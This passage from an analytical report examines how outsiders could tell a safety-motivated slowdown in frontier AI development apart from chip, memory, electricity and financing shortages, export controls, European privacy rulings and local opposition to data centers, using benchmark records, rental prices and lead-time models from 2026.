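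Choosing the date of the break after looking at the data makes false alarms more likely and can greatly change the estimated size of the break. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated how fast its own models were improving before and after several possible dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, it went from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure covers such a short period that one strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, accounts for most of it. Similarly, dating a slowdown from the last good release before a quiet summer would exaggerate the slowdown. Using a date fixed in advance, such as the day a company announces a pause, avoids this problem but doesn't solve the shortage of data.

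### One company, or the whole frontier

Whichever company is ahead holds the ECI record. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026, Google DeepMind set two and Anthropic set one. Before June 2026, Anthropic could therefore have delayed any of its public models by six weeks without changing the record.

Delays at the leading developer matter more, but often only briefly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record from 158.6 to 161.7 on 23 April 2026. If OpenAI had held back the whole GPT-5.5 family until 4 June, the public record would have been about 3 points lower for six weeks. Claude Fable 5 would have overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro five days later. If Anthropic had instead delayed Claude Fable 5 by six weeks, the record would have been less than a point lower. These estimates assume that the rival kept to its schedule, but it might have changed its plans if it had seen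 the leader stop.

Public scores also leave out models that a company has trained but not released to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users in April, and the model doesn't appear among Epoch AI's records, although Anthropic scored it at roughly 161 on its own version of the index, above the public record at the time. Withholding a model can make the frontier look slower while its developer keeps training the next one, whereas after a training pause, releases continue for months as finished models come out, and the gap appears later.

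To tell the two apart, an analyst needs to know when each training run began and ended, as well as when the model was released. Outsiders usually learn only the release date. Evaluators with access to unreleased models can measure more recent progress. Globaia reports that METR measured faster recent progress at Anthropic than the company had published, mainly because METR included newer models that customers could not yet use.

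### Slower than what?

That measurement came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic is now developing its systems about twice as quickly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

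Suppose the central estimate is right and a company's models were improving by 14 points a year until AI assistance made 28 possible. The company holds itself to 21 for safety reasons. Its progress is then 50% faster than the year before but 25% slower than it could have been. A journalist comparing the two years would report record progress, and the company could truthfully say that it had slowed down.

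People could disagree in much the same way about the actual record for 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with about 153 points. A year later, the record would have been 167 if it had risen by 14 points a year, or 181 at twice that rate. Fable 5.2 scored 174, seven points from each. Some of the rise may come from revisions to the index, but these would have to be very large to settle the matter. Someone who takes the rate before reasoning models, 6 points a year, as normal would find the idea of a slowdown absurd.

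Extending the old trend gives a poor baseline if the conditions behind it have changed, though it is the usual choice because it requires no judgement about what was possible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If METR is right, a trend from before that assistance understates what Anthropic could now do and makes any holding back harder to detect. Each week of delay also loses more progress when progress is faster. A six-week pause loses 3.2 points at 28 points a year, compared with 1.6 at half that rate.

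### Was AI slowing in mid-2026?

In the spring of 2026 the main question was whether AI had begun to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed to the revenue of frontier companies, which grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But revenue depends on demand and prices as well as capability. Growth in the total was also speeding up partly because Anthropic, whose sales were growing about tenfold a year, made up a growing share of it.

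Between 23 April and the end of August, the ECI record rose by less than one point, when the trend implied about five. By 1 September Fable 5 had held the record for 84 days, longer than any model since OpenAI's o1 at the start of 2025, but the record was still inside Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-holder. By the middle of September GPT-6 Astra had scored 166, almost exactly on the trend. The simplest reading is that the summer shortfall was ordinary scatter, although a real slowdown followed by a recovery would have looked the same. Officials delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 during those months, but that doesn't explain the shortfall, because GPT-5.6 scored below the existing record when it arrived.

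Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued in August that nobody could settle whether AI was "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". Either claim needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, and no measure of AI capability has that property. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in METR's data that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling at a steady rate while the real pace of improvement changed.

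Lewis's objection is strong against claims about acceleration but weaker against claims about delay. If a model that would have been ready in March is ready in May, it is two months late on any scale that ranks models in the right order. Measuring a slowdown in weeks avoids much of the problem, but it still requires estimating when the model would otherwise have been ready.

Sceptics also had evidence from work inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. An extrapolation from ECI scores implied that the best models in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. OpenAI's figure for its own work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and from June to October it grew much more slowly than such forecasts predicted. This is good evidence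 that the forecasts were wrong about everyday research work, but it doesn't show that development slowed, because growth can be slower than forecast and still be faster than before.

The two sides were mostly measuring different work. The ECI and METR's original tasks consist largely of problems whose answers a computer can check, which also makes them easier to train on. METR's November update included work that requires more judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two models at the top of the ECI fell short of the standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Weak results on such tasks may mean that AI is improving slowly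 at this kind of work, but it would take a longer series of results to show whether that improvement has slowed.

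## Shortages of chips, electricity and money

Even clear evidence of a slowdown doesn't identify its cause. In 2026 chipmakers could not keep up with orders, large data centers needed more electricity than many utilities could supply quickly, and AI companies' share prices fell sharply in the autumn. Any of these could have delayed a training run even if no one was worried about safety. But they take different amounts of time to cause delays and affect prices differently, so outsiders have some chance of telling them apart.

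At any time, one limit, called the binding constraint, usually determines how fast AI development can go, and easing any other limit doesn't speed it up. A company with 100,000 chips but only enough electricity for 60,000 can't start a training run sooner by buying more chips. News of a shortage doesn't show that the shortage delayed a particular run, because the company may have been waiting for something else.

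### How a chip shortage delays a training run

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the most advanced processors for Nvidia and AMD in factories called fabs. It then uses a packaging method called CoWoS to mount each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies it with data quickly. The HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A processor can't be used for training without packaging and memory, so whichever of the three is scarcest limits how many AI chips reach customers.

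Chips, electricity and money were all scarce in 2026. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand "has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that in September TSMC was still short of packaging and of capacity on its most advanced production lines. Nvidia and Apple had most of that capacity, but Amazon's chip-design unit had recently obtained more. Anthropic rents many of Amazon's chips, so how TSMC allocates capacity could help Anthropic while delaying a rival.

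Building more fabs takes years. According to 张's report on TSMC's results, *台积电法说会*, the company had nearly 25 projects under way in October. A new fab in Tainan should reach volume production in the first half of 2028. One in Arizona should reach it in the third quarter of 2027; its building was finished and workers were installing equipment. Packaging can expand faster, but the equipment alone has lead times of at least seven to nine months, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) puts TSMC's planned packaging capacity at 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, up from an estimated 130,000 at the end of 2026.

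Memory was the most visible shortage. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reported that the contract price of a common chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. DDR5 is ordinary computer memory and, like HBM, a type of DRAM. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the three big producers had favoured HBM over other memory. AI companies need both kinds, because AI agents do much of their work on servers that use ordinary memory. A memory shortage can therefore limit how many agents a company runs for its customers or its own researchers, even if it has enough chips for pretraining.

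The producers also chose to limit supply. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes the shortage mainly to demand from AI data centers but also to "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that producers put profitability ahead of volume. Their choice slows AI development but has nothing to do with safety.

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by years. CSIS expects no relief from SK Hynix's new plants until at least late 2027. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, expects the turning point in 2028. Herbst reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028, and that SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. The latest dates come from sellers, who benefit if customers believe them and sign long contracts. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the opposite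 risk, that producers will build too much.

Delivered chips still need servers, cooling and cabling before they can run. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. About 16 million of these were running at that date if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Using chip sales to date the arrival of new compute can therefore place it three months or more too early.

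### Does a shortage reach the frontier companies?

A shortage can be severe for most buyers but mild for the largest ones. 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), citing a research report, said in June that cloud companies had no AI chips left to rent on demand and that a buyer of 1,000 chips would wait 12 to 15 months. Frontier companies hold long contracts and can outbid almost anyone. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half.

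In the spring of 2026, Anthropic responded to a shortage of compute by agreeing to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, that is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The shortage cost Anthropic money, but the deal gave it the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s without waiting for a new data center to be built. Anyone who blames a shortage for a delay at a frontier company should explain why the company couldn't solve the problem by spending more, as Anthropic did.

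AI companies will have less room to avoid a chip shortage by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together have a fifth of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It would double in two and a half years and pass 80% in about five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry could add compute, and a chip shortage would slow them directly.

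### How an electricity shortage delays a training run

A data center needs a connection to the grid, and the grid needs enough generation to supply it. Before connecting a large customer, a utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and it may have to build new ones, so a finished data center may still have to wait for power. In 2022 Dominion Energy warned developers in part of northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, that limits on its transmission lines could delay full service to new projects until about 2026. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was short of electricity rather than chips, and had chips in stock that it could not plug in.

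Epoch AI estimated that xAI's original Colossus data center needs around 300 megawatts and that a center with over a million chips needs more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The biggest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Meta's Hyperion data center, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has an expected lead time of four to five years. But xAI finished the first part of Colossus in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years, and used on-site gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. Companies can sometimes avoid the wait this way, but it costs more and causes more pollution.

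TSMC would lose money on fabs built for data centers that never open, so it has a reason to check whether its customers can get power. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported that the company had sent a team to the United States to check on electricity and construction. In October TSMC said that demand exceeded what it could make, even after allowing for power supply and customers' finances, and that supply would be even tighter in 2027. If this is right, chips were a tighter limit than electricity for the industry as a whole, although individual sites could still be waiting for power. TSMC was trying to reassure nervous investors, but it was also spending $60–64 billion that year on the assumption that the demand was real.

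### The lead-time model

In 2025 Epoch AI combined these delays into a simple model of how growth in compute could slow by itself. A small company can rent chips within days. A larger one has to buy them, then build a data center, and eventually pay for new power plants and fabs:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
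| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concluded from these estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Lengthening lead times would delay this to around 2035.

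A rough calculation reproduces those five extra years. A 2.2-fold expansion is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34), so each expansion should take about four months longer than the one before. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five expansions, and the extra waits of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months add up to five years. By the fifth expansion, compute would be growing only about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, without anyone having announced a pause or changed their mind.

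The model assumes that investors pay for one expansion at a time and wait to see what it earns before paying for the next. They would not have to wait if they could judge the returns earlier, for example from better benchmarks of economic value. Companies can also shorten some lead times, as xAI did, or apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI thinks lead times might grow by as little as four months for each tenfold expansion. By the same arithmetic, the delay to the trillion-dollar cluster would then be less than two years.

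The model describes a company's total compute, so it doesn't directly predict the size of a training run. Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, as companies gave training a larger share of their chips.

OpenAI's spending has so far grown faster than the model suggests. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, whereas the first step of the calculation above implies growth of about 1.8 times. This is probably because OpenAI rents most of its compute and can take over capacity that others began building years ago. The lead times still apply to the industry, but they won't fully affect OpenAI until it runs out of other companies' capacity to rent.

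An earlier forecast by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was also premature. It predicted that growth in training compute would slow because of its cost, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors, and suggested that the slowdown might already have begun. CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, which works out at growth of about 5.3 times a year. Growth since 2020 has been almost as fast, because companies spent enough to overcome the obstacles. A prediction that compute growth must soon slow is therefore weak evidence that a shortage caused any particular delay.

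### How investors' doubts reach a training run

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have paid for most of their data centers with profits from their other businesses. A fall in Alphabet's share price doesn't reduce Google's cash. But by 2026, according to Epoch AI, capital spending was using up most of these companies' operating profits. In October, The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they took in. Such companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so their plans depend more on lenders and investors.

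OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute and pay for it with revenue and investors' money. If such a company's valuation halves, it has to sell twice as large a stake to raise the same sum. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius are even more exposed, because they borrow to buy chips and repay the loans from their customers' rent. *Banks are getting nervous about lending to data center operators* (Mark, 2026) described lenders looking more closely at cash flow, construction deadlines and whether customers could get out of their contracts.

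These shortages take time to slow training. If a bank turns down a loan in November 2026 for a data center that would have taken 18 months to build, the missing chips would not affect training until the middle of 2028. The frontier company that had planned to rent them might then train a smaller model or start later. So a training run that stopped in November 2026 did not stop because that month's loans fell through. Managers worried about next year's funding can cut their budget for experiments immediately, but such cuts would show up in hiring and new orders as well as in one training run.

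The autumn sell-off began before the US midterm elections and got worse after them. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction, as Reuters explained in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

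Credit tightened in the following days. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of Reuters reporting, said that lenders had set stricter terms even for projects whose debt was guaranteed by a large technology company, and that smaller cloud companies had shelved bond sales. Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, said that banks were selling off debt tied to data centers and chips.

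Four large technology companies still planned as much as $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gave the plans as about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44% and left its investment budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

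These figures are consistent with the fall in share prices, because shareholders were estimating profits for many years ahead, while the companies were paying for projects they had already started. The plans also date from October, before the worst of the fall, so they can't show how companies responded to it. The first good evidence of a response will be the companies' plans for 2027 and their orders for chips to be delivered in 2028.

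Investors and governments have withdrawn money from AI before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had failed to deliver on its promises, and public funding for AI research ended at most British universities. US defence agencies also cut their AI funding in those years. In the late 1980s sales of specialised AI computers collapsed as cheaper workstations caught up with them, and US government funding shrank again. Researchers call these periods AI winters. Safety played no part in them. Disappointing results led to the cuts, so research was already progressing more slowly than its backers had expected. A future winter might start the same way, and an analyst who blamed the whole slowdown on a lack of money would miss the technical problems that had led investors to withdraw.

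### The price and quantity test

Economists distinguish a shortage of supply from a loss of demand by looking at prices and quantities together. When sellers can't deliver enough, buyers bid against each other, so prices rise and buyers get less than they want. When buyers want less, sellers cut prices and still sell less. An investor pullback reduces demand because companies with less money order fewer chips.

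The memory market in 2026 is a clear case of limited supply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, while shipments grew by only about 4%. If both figures cover the same year, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level (4.69/1.04). The shortage arose because demand grew much faster than producers could or would expand, not because supply fell.

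Safety restraint is harder to detect because it also reduces demand. A company that cancels a training run wants less compute, just like a company that has run out of money. In a growing market, moreover, prices and quantities may keep rising despite the restraint. Suppose that a 1% rise in the price of compute reduces demand by 1% and increases supply by 0.25%. If buyers would want D times as much compute as before at the old price, then:

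New price ÷ old price = D^(1/1.25)

New quantity ÷ old quantity = D^(0.25/1.25)

If demand triples, the price rises to 2.4 times its original level and the quantity rises by 25%. If demand only doubles because several companies show restraint, the price still rises to 1.7 times its original level and the quantity by 15%. A market report would show a boom in both cases, so only someone who knew that demand would otherwise have tripled could tell that restraint had removed a third of it.

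Telling a safety-motivated slowdown from an investor pullback requires knowing how much compute each company has and how it divides that compute between research and serving customers. For example, a company might plan to have 150,000 chips next year, with 90,000 for research and 60,000 for customers. If a chip shortage limits it to 110,000, it might still use 60,000 for customers, leaving 50,000 for research. If investors pull back and it can afford only 110,000, it might divide them the same way. If it slows down for safety, it may still take all 150,000, but cut research to 50,000 and use the other 100,000 to serve customers.

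Research compute falls by the same amount whether the cause is safety-motivated restraint, a shortage or a pullback in spending, so a cut is poor evidence of safety concern by itself. It is much better evidence if the company had both the chips and the money for more research. Total compute distinguishes restraint from the other two causes, and prices distinguish a shortage from a pullback. The kind of research cut is also useful evidence, since a company worried about safety should spare its safety experiments.

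The table sets out what each cause predicts, compared with what would have happened without it:

| | Chip or memory shortage | Electricity shortage | Investor pullback | Safety restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Higher for chips, memory and rented compute | Higher for electricity and rented compute; chip prices may ease | Lower for chips and rented compute | Lower for rented compute if many companies take part |
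| Quantities | Fewer chips shipped | Chips shipped, but fewer switched on | Fewer chips ordered, then fewer shipped | Fewer or smaller training runs; chip shipments may hardly change |
| Spending | Often higher, because each chip costs more | Moves towards power plants and grid equipment | Lower | Much the same at first |
| Idle capacity | Very little | Chips in storage and buildings without power | Chips that nobody is renting | Some, unless the company resells or redeploys it |
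| Compute for research | Lower, along with the total | Lower, along with the total | Lower, along with the total | Lower, while the total holds up |
| Pattern across companies | Worst for those with weak supply contracts | Worst where the grid is crowded | Worst for those that depend on loans and new investors | Starts at companies with a worrying model or a commitment to slow down |

Which companies slow down, and in what order, is often the easiest evidence for outsiders to check. An investor pullback should hurt CoreWeave before it hurts Google, so if Google cut back its training while CoreWeave was still expanding, a shortage of money would be an unlikely explanation.

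### What the prices showed in 2026

Prices for rented compute rose for most of the year. Epoch AI put the increase at about 30% by May. 中财网 reported in June that one-year contracts for an H100 had risen from $1.70 an hour to $2.35. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius would raise its on-demand prices for four Nvidia GPU models by 17% to 21% from October.

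If the November sell-off had come with a large and immediate loss of demand for chips, rental prices should have fallen. In the week to 28 November the price of renting Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7%, to $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100 and H200 also became more expensive, while the newer B300 fell to $10.85. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported that same week that TSMC still could not meet demand for its advanced chips.

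This looks much more like limited supply than a pullback. But one week of mixed price changes is weak evidence, and a pullback in loans for future data centers wouldn't have affected rents yet. The prices are even weaker evidence about safety restraint, because with so many customers waiting, others could have rented any chips that OpenAI or Anthropic left unused, and rents would hardly have moved.

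The price figures are also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a mid-October index of actual transactions with a sample of advertised rates, whose median was 29% higher at $3.53. That gap is about as large as the whole increase that Epoch AI reported for the early part of the year. Switching from one measure to the other partway through a series can therefore make it look as if there is a shortage when there isn't, or hide a real one.

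### Where the test fails

Long contracts can delay evidence of both shortages and falling demand. A frontier company that agreed in 2025 to rent chips for several years pays the agreed price whatever happens to the market, and may have to keep paying for chips it no longer wants. Published rental prices mostly reflect what smaller customers pay at short notice. In the memory market, SK Hynix has already committed more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements. But a contract may not guarantee supply in a severe shortage. Team Group's head said that suppliers weren't delivering the contracted volumes, so the company was paying 30% to 50% more on the open market to make up the difference.

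Sellers can also ration goods instead of raising prices. Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*, reported in June that TSMC could not meet demand but intended to keep prices stable. Someone looking only at TSMC's prices could conclude there was no shortage. When a seller rations, the length of the queue and the price its customers charge when they resell are better evidence of a shortage.

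A company that slows its AI development can let others use its chips. Company A rented its idle chips to customers while its engineers worked on security, so total compute use did not fall, and a rival could have rented the chips for a training run. The Colossus deal shows that this can happen on a very large scale. Nothing suggests that xAI gave up the data center out of caution, but market prices and quantities would have looked the same if it had. Only xAI's records of what it had planned to train there could settle the question.

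Laws can also act through lenders. In late November, El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) reported that banks were holding back large loans for data centers in Asia because new US restrictions on AI chips might hurt the borrowers. Export policy would then have caused both the borrowers' shortage of money and the chipmakers' loss of demand.

Safety news can also influence investors. When Asian chip shares fell in October, 박 reported that investors were worried at once about calls to slow AI development, returns on AI spending, funding and rising interest rates. If talk of pacing makes investors expect lower profits, they may sell their shares, lenders may tighten their terms, and a data center may open late or never. The figures would then match the table's description of an investor pullback, even though safety concerns had started it. Share prices react to news within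 minutes, so an analyst could in principle compare trading just before and just after a call for pacing, but other news usually affects prices at the same time. On 15 October, the day TSMC tried to calm the market, traders were also reacting to a rise in US inflation.

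## Laws and public opposition with other aims

Export controls, privacy rules and local votes against data centers can all slow AI development, although many of their backers have aims other than safety. Classifying such a measure requires knowing what its backers wanted, which part of AI development it restricts, and whether development then slowed. These answers often support different classifications.

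### US export controls on chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Del Sozzo et al. (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the official reason is national security, meaning limits on the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of the controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", which sounds closer to a safety motive. One test for separating the two motives is whether a rule's supporters would object to the same chips in American hands. Most supporters of the export controls would not, so national security is the better label.

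The controls affect AI development by restricting access to compute, and Chinese companies found ways around them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the controls made AI development in China more costly and less certain, and that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip Nvidia made to comply with them. Other companies rented chips abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas data centers supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute.

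Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centers outside the United States need a licence to supply Chinese clients with significant computing power. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Tencent's president told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect training timelines. An executive may welcome an outside excuse for a late model, but lenders and suppliers also changed their plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

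Losing all their overseas compute would return Chinese firms to roughly their total compute of four or five months earlier. This assumes that overseas compute is 30% of their total and that the total is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the recent world rate for AI chip sales (ln(1/0.7) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.39 years). The loss would be smaller if Washington granted licences, and larger if the rule also slowed later growth.

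The effect of the new rule will be hard to isolate. Beijing had already withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China despite holding some export licences. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the blocked shipment equalled about three-fifths of the million H100 equivalents that one think tank expected Chinese firms to be renting abroad at the end of 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also reports that American AI companies were clamping down on their Chinese rivals' methods at the same time. If Tencent's next model is late, Chinese industrial policy may be part of the reason.

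Evidence on the earlier controls is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign of reduced innovation, and affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But chipmakers could be innovating more while the AI developers who need their chips fall behind. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that hardware controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival states, but better algorithms are only one source of progress. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) noted that Chinese labs had been catching up with American ones before the November rule, though they might have caught up faster with more chips.

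Slowing companies that are behind doesn't directly slow the frontier. During a chip shortage, export controls may even speed it up slightly, because chips that China can't buy go to other customers.

Export law can also apply to finished models, as it did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that an official letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could have access. The company couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. The suspension need not have delayed the training of the next model.

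### European privacy and competition law

Between 2023 and 2025, several American companies launched AI products late in the European Union, or temporarily withdrew them, because of privacy or competition laws. The EU adopted its main privacy law in 2016, before large language models existed, so lawmakers can't have meant it to slow them. A regulator could still use such a law because of later fears about AI.

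Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, eight days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The authority's complaints concerned a data leak, the legal basis for collecting personal data and the lack of age checks. The remedies a regulator accepts are often better evidence of its motive than the date of its order. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy four weeks after the order, having added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check. None of these changes made the model less capable or easier to control.

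Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU about nine weeks after its wide release in May 2023, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its assistant after the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Meta released its largest model to date less than six weeks later, so the dispute had no obvious effect on its training schedule.

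Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when it withheld its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones in 2024. The features arrived about five months after the American launch, in the same software update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so Apple might have delayed a full European launch until then even without the law. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, suspected that Apple was avoiding competition. Delays like these reduce a global developer's revenue and supply of user data, but they don't necessarily slow its research.

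### Local opposition to data centers

Local opposition in the United States affects an earlier stage, the construction of data centers. Voters decided 41 local data center measures in ten states on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, put the number of states at thirteen. According to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and 77% of voters overall rejected data center development.

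Voters mostly had local reasons. Mahoney describes anger about utility bills and about water and air pollution. He also describes an organizer in Florida who heard about bills and data centers at almost every door. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. Concern about that expansion could include some fear of AI itself.

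States have acted for similar reasons. In July New York imposed a moratorium of up to a year on new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts. The purpose was to protect the environment and the grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Maine's legislature had earlier approved an 18-month pause. The governor vetoed it after lawmakers declined to exempt a project in the town of Jay.

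Several trackers publish totals for the effect on construction. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* covers the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter, and Fortune (2026) reported Data Center Watch's total for 2025. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives third-quarter figures from another company, Relae.

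| Period | What the tracker counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae counted only cancellations, so the fall in the last row doesn't mean that opposition weakened. It counted 16, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of these projects and zoning bans ended four. Developers withdrew the other five, perhaps partly because of money or power supply.

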